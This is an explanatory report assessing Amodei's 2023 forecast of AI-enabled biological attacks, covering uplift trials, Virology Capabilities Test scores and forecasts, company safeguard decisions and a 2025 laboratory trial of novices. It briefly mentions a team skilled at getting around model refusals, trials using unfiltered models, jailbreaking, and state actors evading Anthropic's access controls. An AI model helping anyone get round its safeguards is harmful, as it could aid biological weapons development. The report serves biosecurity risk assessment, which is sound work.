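Predicting when models could enable an attack requires knowing how fast they are improving, not just that they are improving. Suppose an attacker is missing ten steps and, as with a ten-step break-in, needs all of them. If one model can supply two and the next, larger one can supply four, a straight line reaches ten after three more generations. It will take longer if the remaining steps are harder, and models may never supply all ten if one is a manual skill that written advice can't convey.

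The warning was expert judgement, backed by unpublished tests and a real trend in computing power, rather than the extension of a fitted curve. Anthropic had good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a list of the steps that models can supply would help an attacker. It is less clear why the company could not have published the scores alone for models of different sizes.

### How senators and the press took it

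Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the written testimony beforehand. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that he opened by putting the most severe biological dangers two years away and added that the time "may be shorter". He had therefore dropped the upper end of Amodei's two-to-three-year range before Amodei began to speak. Later Blumenthal conflated the biological risk with superhuman AI, which he thought was perhaps a couple of years off, and Amodei replied that truly autonomous models would take longer to arrive than the biological risks.

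None of the senators asked how Anthropic had made the extrapolation, or what result would show that it was wrong. Blumenthal came closest when he contrasted Anthropic's use of leading experts with another company's use of graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise. Senator Josh Hawley was more interested in Google's stake in Anthropic, foreign labour and the risk to Taiwan's chip factories. Amodei used the forecast again when discussing the factories, and said that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years.

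Amodei described the medium-term risks as an "alarming combination of imminence and severity" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists countered such headlines, arguing that AI in its current form was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. Both could be right, because the article's prediction was about use and Amodei's written forecast was about ability.

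### Two trials and a review

In January 2024, two organisations published experiments that compared people using AI models with people using only the internet. One was RAND, an American research institute. Its president, Jason Matheny, had raised concerns similar to Amodei's before the Senate in March 2023, so RAND was unlikely to be biased against Amodei's warning.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an experiment in which teams of three people had seven weeks to plan a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work each. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. Most teams were meant to combine experience in strategy, biology and AI. The researchers added two teams with little background in biology or AI, and one team of specialists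 in getting around a model's refusals.

Eight experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), half of them judging the biology and half the operation. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that is weak in either its operation or its biology gets a low overall score. One team scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, for an overall score of 2.37.

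| Teams | Access | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Four mixed teams | Internet only | 3.52 |
| Four mixed teams | Internet and model A | 3.64 |
| Four mixed teams | Internet and model B | 2.96 |
| Two teams new to biology and AI | Internet and a model | 1.69 |
| One team of AI specialists | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

Taken together, the mixed teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to use. Model A refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The AI specialists did best, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to their careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. That team's plan was also scored without the final round of discussion, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

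With only twelve mixed teams, the trial could detect only a large effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the models could have helped or hurt by roughly a point. The researchers tested planning but not laboratory work, and wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Walsh (2024) thought RAND had overstated the result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since a plan is only part of an attack.

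The other experiment, reported in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger. The participants were 50 people with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet. The others also had GPT-4, and the experts among them used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written tasks covering the stages of an attack from idea to release.

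Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save time. OpenAI still read the results as a sign that the model might help experts a little, and warned that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. It also found that people using only the internet could locate dangerous information more easily than it had expected. This is not reassuring, even though it reduces the uplift from a model.

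Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed this work in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found four studies of whether language models help people plan attacks. The earliest, from 2023, had students without scientific training question chatbots. It concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group. The others were the RAND and OpenAI trials and a brief report in which Anthropic described "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave few details of the method.

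Peppin and colleagues called the research nascent and often speculative, and concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. Their main complaint was that the research only examined access to information, when an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills. They found no experiment connecting a model's answers to any of these later stages. They also questioned whether progress would be smooth enough to extrapolate. They argued that specialised biological models would improve less predictably than other kinds of AI because their training data are expensive and scattered. They also doubted that training compute was a reliable guide to danger, since smaller models sometimes match larger ones.

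That is a serious objection to how Amodei reached the forecast, but it does not show whether the forecast was right. Peppin and colleagues wrote that their findings offered no conclusions about future models and that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

### What tests of old models can show

A defender of the forecast could reply that it was about later models. Amodei had said that the models of 2023 were unreliable, and Anthropic had said that their effect was probably small, so a trial of those models would be expected to find little or no effect. According to DailyAI, RAND's Mouton said when the trial came out that the failure of the models available then did not rule out success by later ones.

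The reply is correct, but it defends the forecast only until the predicted window opens, and it gives no reason to believe the extrapolation. Researchers could have produced evidence against the extrapolation only by running the same trial on several generations of models and finding that the effect wasn't growing.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that models from 2024 were already dangerous. They describe conversations in which three such models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They also dispute that hands-on, unwritten knowledge is a strong barrier, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb. RAND published this paper too, so it was not firmly committed to the reassuring conclusion of 2024.

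Their evidence concerns the quality of instructions. It doesn't show how many novices could follow those instructions, or how much better novices would do with them than with published papers. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without expert training, but it involved explosives, which, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive.

### Missing knowledge

Amodei's most direct prediction was that models would be able to supply all the missing knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from decisions Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2025, shortly before the predicted period began.

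Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections a model needs as its abilities grow. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stronger safeguards for models that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it found that the model helped novices somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The company decided that this model didn't need ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing the safeguards anyway because it expected that models in the near future might need them.

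In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. They included automatic filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model. According to a news report copied by Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and was by then Anthropic's chief scientist, said that someone could try to make a dangerous virus with the model's help and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

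Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule the danger out, so the decision does not show that the forecast had come true. The company wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Under its policy, a model gets the stronger safeguards if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it.

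For scoring the forecast, the use of safeguards is weak evidence about what a model can do. Suppose a company requires safeguards unless it is 90% sure that a model is below a dangerous threshold. That is a sensible rule for preventing disasters, but the company would have to switch them on at an 11% chance that the model is above the threshold, when the ability is still probably absent. Poor tests can also trigger safeguards by leaving the company too uncertain.

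This is still some evidence that models' abilities were moving in the direction Amodei predicted. Anthropic said it had been able to rule out the need for ASL-3 for every previous model, and it attributed the change to continued improvement in the models' knowledge and abilities.

OpenAI followed a similar course. Its "High" threshold covers models that could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating a biological or chemical threat. BGR reported that OpenAI's o3 model was still below that level in June 2025, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, the company expected coming models to reach it. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI wrote that this was a precaution and that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully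 help a novice cause severe biological harm. An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company couldn't be sure, but thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release the model without strong safeguards.

Unlike Anthropic's decision, OpenAI's gives Amodei's forecast some support from outside his own company. But the two companies faced similar public pressure and used similar tests, so their decisions are not fully independent. Other results from the period were mixed. Models had outscored expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problems, but in a 2025 laboratory trial, AI helped novices less than forecasters had expected.

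This evidence suggests that, two years after the warning, models were supplying much more of the missing knowledge than they had in 2023. No public evidence proves that they could supply all of it.

### More people able to attack

Amodei also expected models to give "many more" people the technical ability to attack. He gave no figure for how many had it in 2023, which makes this hard to check. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Amodei did not say whether adding 3,000 people, a 10% rise, would count as "many more", or whether it would take a much more serious increase, such as a million.

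Knowledge is also not the only thing such people lack. In late 2024, OpenAI said that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to do so, because they lacked hands-on laboratory skills. The High classification the following July shows only that OpenAI had become less confident of this.

The most concrete evidence from the forecast period concerns people who already had expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that between December and August it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the cases involved researchers seeking help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Such work can have a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic said it was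 difficult to tell what the researchers intended.

Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were linked to significant research with both peaceful and military uses, and that they regularly got around its access controls. It did not conclude that Claude was about to enable an attack. The findings are worrying, but Amodei's 2023 warning was about people who lacked expertise and would get it from a model. Helping researchers who can already enhance viruses might make them faster, but it doesn't increase the number of people able to attack.

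Expert opinion has shifted towards Amodei's view, but the question is not settled. Bettelheim and Owens also report that in September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a survey of over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% said that AI was already adding meaningfully to the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would be within two to three years. That figure combines people who thought the danger had arrived with people who expected it within the same interval Amodei had given three years earlier.

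### Attacks

Amodei's written testimony does not predict that an attack will happen, though some of his spoken remarks could easily give that impression. A large-scale attack between July 2025 and July 2026, two to three years after the testimony, would have been hard to miss, but small or failed attempts could have gone unnoticed. In August 2026, just after that period, RAND was still treating AI-enabled biological weapons as a risk to prevent, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable".

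Even a year without any attack would be little evidence either way, because biological attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among the 209,706 terrorist attacks of the previous 50 years, or about 0.017% (their report misprints the share as 0.0001%). At least half of the 36 killed nobody.

Suppose the yearly chance of a large-scale biological attack was 0.1% without AI, and AI raised it to 2%. That would be a twentyfold increase, and surely a grave threat to national security. But a year without an attack would still be 98% likely, compared with 99.9% if AI had made no difference. These probabilities are so close that a year without an attack can't show whether the warning was right.

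### Scoring a "substantial risk"

Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Amodei's warning can't be graded this way because he described a "substantial risk" without giving a probability. Suppose that models did not become able to supply all the missing knowledge by July 2026. His score would be a good 0.04 if he meant 20%, but a bad 0.49 if he meant 70%.

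The event is also poorly defined. Amodei named a date but, unlike the MMLU forecasters of 2021, no test or score. To let people score his forecast, he could have given, for example, a 40% chance that by July 2026, novices using the best model with its safeguards removed would complete a harmless laboratory exercise at twice the rate of novices using the internet.

Amodei's written testimony warned of what would happen without guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI then built guardrails. If their public models fail to help an attacker, the safeguards may be the reason, so only tests on unrestricted models, such as the model OpenAI gave its experts in 2024, can check his prediction. At the hearing, he was also worried about powerful models that anyone can download, since a developer can't monitor their use or withdraw access.

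The warning still looks sound as advice to start preparing. A 10% chance of a disaster on that scale would justify expensive precautions, even though the disaster would probably not happen, and by mid-2025 both companies found that they could no longer confidently rule the danger out. But its forecast of what models would be able to do was too vague to mark right or wrong.

In 2023 Anthropic itself proposed an experiment that would have helped. It would repeatedly measure how much models speed up work towards causing harm, compared with a search engine. Running the same trial on each new generation of models would show how this uplift changes over time, and the next forecast could extrapolate from that trend instead of from growth in computing power.

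## Expert forecasts of when AI would match virologists

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists on a difficult test. It put the same question to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually in geopolitical tournaments. Unlike Amodei's warning, the question named a test and a standard to reach, so the answers could turn out right or wrong. Most respondents expected AI to reach that standard after 2030, but a model released in April 2025 already met it.

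### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers problems that a young virologist would take to a more experienced colleague. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety to measure practical knowledge that people usually pick up in laboratories rather than from textbooks.

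According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed over 500 questions to the test, drawn from their laboratory work. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate research in virology, and they averaged nearly six. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test focuses on methods that could be used for either medicine or harm, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

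To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their stated specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions.

The expert score of 22.1% is low partly because the marking is strict. In the multiple-choice format, a model or person must select every correct answer and no others. If a question lists five statements, any of which could be true, random guessing gets it right about 3% of the time.

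The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists. According to SecureBio, o3 leads because models have absorbed a whole field's views from scattered papers and forums, so they are good at finding the consensus, while an individual expert often departs from it. In a few cases, models consistently disagreed with the key, and SecureBio wondered how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. If some answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect virologist would score below 100%.

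A high score shows that a model gives good advice about standard methods, but not that a beginner could carry it out. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would speed up their work, and almost all expected large gains. None of them was using language models at work at the time.

### A forecast of after 2030

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had doctorates. The threshold for AI matching virologists was the score of the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). This is a higher bar than the 22.1% average for individual virologists, because team members can correct each other.

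The median respondent put the date after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested human teams and found that o3, released on 16 April 2025, already matched the best team. The forecast was therefore too late by about five years or more.

It is slightly unclear whether o3 met the condition being forecast. The institute's chart of the forecasts is labelled as showing when AI would "outperform" the top team, but the institute found that o3 can "match" it. If o3 only tied with the team, a strict judge might wait for a model with a clear lead. Later models have scored several points higher than o3, so waiting for one could move the date by perhaps a year, and the forecast would still be badly wrong.

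### What the respondents knew

TIME reported in July 2025 that the respondents did not know SecureBio was already testing models on the VCT. SecureBio published the scores in April, two months after the survey closed. Respondents also had no team score to refer to, because the researchers measured it after seeing the forecasts, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

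Models were already close when the survey began. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released ten months earlier in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. OpenAI's o1, which came out as the survey was starting, scored 35.4%, within nine points of the score that later proved sufficient.

TIME took the late dates as a sign that the forecasters did not understand how fast AI was improving. They may just as well have underestimated how good it already was. Suppose a respondent thought the best model scored 10% in December 2024 and would gain 5 points a year. They would have expected AI to reach o3's score in 2031. Starting from o1's actual score of 35.4%, the same rate would have given a date of August 2026. This respondent would also have underestimated the pace, but the wrong starting point accounts for most of the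 error.

Some public results hinted that AI might soon match virologists. On WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, o1 scored about 87%, against 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). But WMDP mostly tests theory, and a biologist could reasonably have believed that AI would take much longer to master practical troubleshooting.

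### A line through the earlier scores

Benchmarks are the natural place to look for a trend that might have given a better forecast than the survey. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they are the only biological risk tests that allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. Justen (2025) charted models' progress on eight biology benchmarks relative to experts, and Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reproduces the chart as evidence of fast improvement. However, the chart came out after the survey, and progress on eight different tests doesn't give a date for outperforming a team of virologists on the VCT.

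The VCT scores allow a rough check. Judging by the test's public leaderboard, four models released by the start of the survey had each set a new record. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 13 points a year. The table extends that line to three later models, whose scores were not used to fit it.

| Model | Release or test date | VCT score | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 24.3% |
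| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% | 52.1% |

The line reaches o3's score in August 2025, four months after o3 did. On this one question, the line was far more accurate than the median respondent's forecast.

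Four scores are too few to put much trust in that result. The usual 95% interval for the slope runs from about 2 to 24 points a year. At the fast end, the line reaches o3's score in early 2025, and at the slow end in 2031, which is about when the respondents expected it. The four scores therefore made the experts' date look unlikely but could not rule it out. The line's close agreement with the two newest models is also partly luck, since it missed o3 by four points.

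Fitting only record scores also affects the forecast. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks the VCT, lists two models released in the last week of February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 31% and GPT-4.5 at 28%, both below o1. Records are the right scores to fit for predicting when any model will pass a threshold, but someone who looked at the latest releases as the survey closed might have concluded that progress had stalled.

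The comparison is also unfair to the respondents, since the line uses scores they didn't have. Even with the scores, a forecaster would have had to guess how well the best human team would do. A guess of 60% would have put the date in November 2026, and a guess of 80% in May 2028. Both dates are too late, but closer than the median forecast. The respondents would probably have gained more from seeing the current scores than from any method of extending them.

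### The risk of an epidemic

The institute also asked experts to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT in a test held in early 2026. TIME's headline was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict".

That headline depends on the experts moving to 1.5% once they heard about o3, which isn't certain. An expert who expected AI to pass the threshold after 2030 would see a pass by early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was improving much faster than expected, and part of the increase may reflect that wider surprise. The same expert might decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed if they learned that models had almost reached the threshold while the survey was under way. The institute told TIME that it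 planned to survey the experts again to see whether their estimates had risen. In a later exercise, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

The superforecasters reacted less strongly to the VCT scenario than the experts, whose estimate rose fivefold. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gives the superforecasters' median as 0.38% without the new ability and 0.7% with it, which is not quite double. The institute describes the two groups' results as similar, which is true of their baselines but not of the increases.

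Other answers suggest that the medians are rough. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This is lower than the 1.5% if AI did well on the VCT, although making a virus is much more direct evidence of danger than passing a written test. With 46 experts, a difference this small could be noise.

The experts' 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% when they were asked to assume three safeguards. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The most advanced models would stay proprietary, since people can strip the protections from a model they have downloaded. Companies still offer capable models for download. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)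 describes the company's first such model, built for coding, reasoning and work as an agent.

Nobody knows how accurate these risk estimates are. As with Amodei's warning, even ten years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence, because that outcome would be 97% likely at an annual risk of 0.3% and 86% likely at 1.5%. The forecasters' error about the VCT date doesn't help much in judging the estimates either, because someone can be badly informed about AI test scores and still have a good sense of how hard it is to start an epidemic, or the reverse.

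### Later forecasts and the 2026 evidence

*AI and Biological Risk* appeared after the o3 result and gives its author's median dates for four abilities.

| Who gets substantial help | With what | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Obtaining and using known biological weapons | Already passed in 2025 |
| Novices | Obtaining and using known biological weapons | Late 2025 |
| Experts | Developing new biological weapons | Late 2026 |
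| Novices | Developing new biological weapons | Early 2028 |

The first two dates are judgements based on VCT scores and on what OpenAI and Anthropic had said about their models. The third is based partly on a trend. The author assumed that GPT-5's time horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, would keep doubling every four months. It would then reach eight hours at 50% success by about April 2026, and at 80% success by about December. The author thought that a model able to do a full day of expert work fairly reliably could probably give experts real help with new research.

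The trend part of this forecast has held up reasonably well. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models had already passed eight hours. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and the post calls them a very weak guide to biology. The date for novices and new weapons has even less support. The author expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) in 2028 and put this ability slightly before it.

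In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. It was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every virologist who had taken the test. It also beat all the human experts on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of work with especially dangerous pathogens, scoring 56.2% and 64.7%. SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard covering more than three years of results and reports that scores are still rising. But on ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting of common laboratory protocols, OpenAI reported a score of 43.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026, against 54% for experts.

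Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with GPT-5.5. Its research plans resembled real postdoctoral projects, and one set of proposed experiments largely matched a study that had not yet been published. This gives some support to the late-2026 date, since the model helped design new research. But producing a good plan for a legitimate study does not come close to creating a new weapon, and the scientists could not fully test the model's knowledge because it often refused to answer.

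Those refusals also make the novice forecast hard to judge. SecureBio thought GPT-5.5 would probably be of limited use to novices because it stayed general and withheld practical details. But that describes how the model behaved, and the forecast was about whether models are able to help novices, which Anthropic and OpenAI had been unable to rule out in mid-2025. The 2026 virology scores do not settle that question either.

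Righetti's report, published by the research institute GovAI, leaves the dates aside and estimates what would follow if AI passed certain thresholds. It considers attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation, and counts an epidemic as one that kills more than 10,000. The calculation is roughly:

annual risk = people able to attack × share who try in a year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic

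Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently make a suitable virus without being stopped. If AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, the number would rise to about 981,000. If one in 20 million of them tried each year, roughly the average rate implied by the report, and a fifth of the attempts spread widely, the risk would be about 1% a year, compared with Righetti's estimate of 0.15% today.

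The higher figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. The low end of that range equals the central estimate for today. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave somewhat lower medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which makes their estimates weaker confirmation of the model. The superforecasters had also taken part in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so the review and the survey are not independent.

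Righetti's laboratory threshold is met when AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus in a randomised trial. A model could answer every VCT question correctly and still not meet this threshold if the people following its advice could not make the experiments work.

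## The 2025 laboratory trial in which AI helped less than forecasters expected

By April 2025, o3 could match the best team of virologists on a written test, but nobody had run a large trial of whether such a model could help a beginner in the laboratory. That summer, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the steps of building a virus, and let half of them use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% finished the main tasks, and that people with AI did no better than people without it. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

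### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and half studied biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, up to a total of 156 hours. The staff told them what to produce but not how, and gave no training except in safety. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

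The participants all had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally stop dangerous conversations. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each result came from.

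The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. This virus is generally simpler to make than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it.

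| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

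The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance (p = 0.059), and people with AI finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference.

Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones. A few extra people who get started on a task can therefore put a group ahead at every step.

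After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers ran an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses far more of the data than the main measure does. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial can't establish it.

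### What nine successes can rule out

The trial had only nine successes in total. Two more among the people with AI would have put their group ahead, reversing the main result.

Suppose AI doubles the success rate, from 4% to 8%. Groups of this size would then average about three successes without AI and six with it, but the AI group would still have fewer successes about one time in ten by chance. Slightly fewer successes in the AI group are therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

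Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they found: 19% without AI and 40% with it. A trial of 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. They calculated that, given the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial's results are clearer on how many extra people succeed with AI. The 95% interval for the difference in success rate between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, had earlier proposed a danger threshold at which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. Mid-2025 models probably fell short of that threshold, at least for people with only eight weeks, because the gain was unlikely to reach 7 points even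 on an easier virus.

Real attackers would face difficulties that the trial left out. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants did each task separately instead of using the product of one in the next. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and be better at using AI than the participants were. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do.

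### Forecasts of the result

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people in each group would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
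| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. With so few respondents in each group, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but their order stayed the same in more than three quarters of the institute's checks using resampled data.

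The ranking of the forecaster groups also depends on which quantity is scored. The virologists greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, but their medians imply that AI multiplies the success rate by only 1.3, almost exactly what the trial's pooled model estimated for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2, and the whole sample's medians imply 2.25. The trial's interval for this ratio extends to 2.62, so it can't rule out any of these. The trial does contradict the forecast that about a quarter of the people with AI would succeed, since that would have been 21 people and four succeeded.

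The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in this trial, whereas respondents to the institute's earlier survey had underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test. Both errors would make sense if people underestimated how much knowledge models contain and overestimated how much a beginner can do with it.

Three months later, the institute told the forecasters the result and asked 65 of them again about the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's own count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and 9 raised theirs, although its summary describes most as lowering them. This small reaction to a surprising result is reasonable if forecasters thought that the main limits on such an epidemic lay elsewhere, or that the next generation of models would do better.

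### A fourfold gain on a computer

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems (estimate 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies used models from the same generation, including o3, but participants in the second did all their work on a computer.

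Ten of the participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were each assigned to work with or without AI, usually on a single longer task. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The eight sets of problems included the Virology Capabilities Test. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

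Despite the fourfold gain, novices using AI still got most problems wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the success rates as 5% without AI and 17% with it, a ratio of 3.4, which is somewhat below the main estimate. According to the post, the task closest to actual misuse also gave the noisiest results.

Even so, the gap between the two studies is probably real. The lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval for the ratio, 2.63, is just above the upper end of the trial's, 2.62. The studies had different participants and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving from computer tasks to lab work, but it does show that it's risky to assume a gain in one will carry over to the other.

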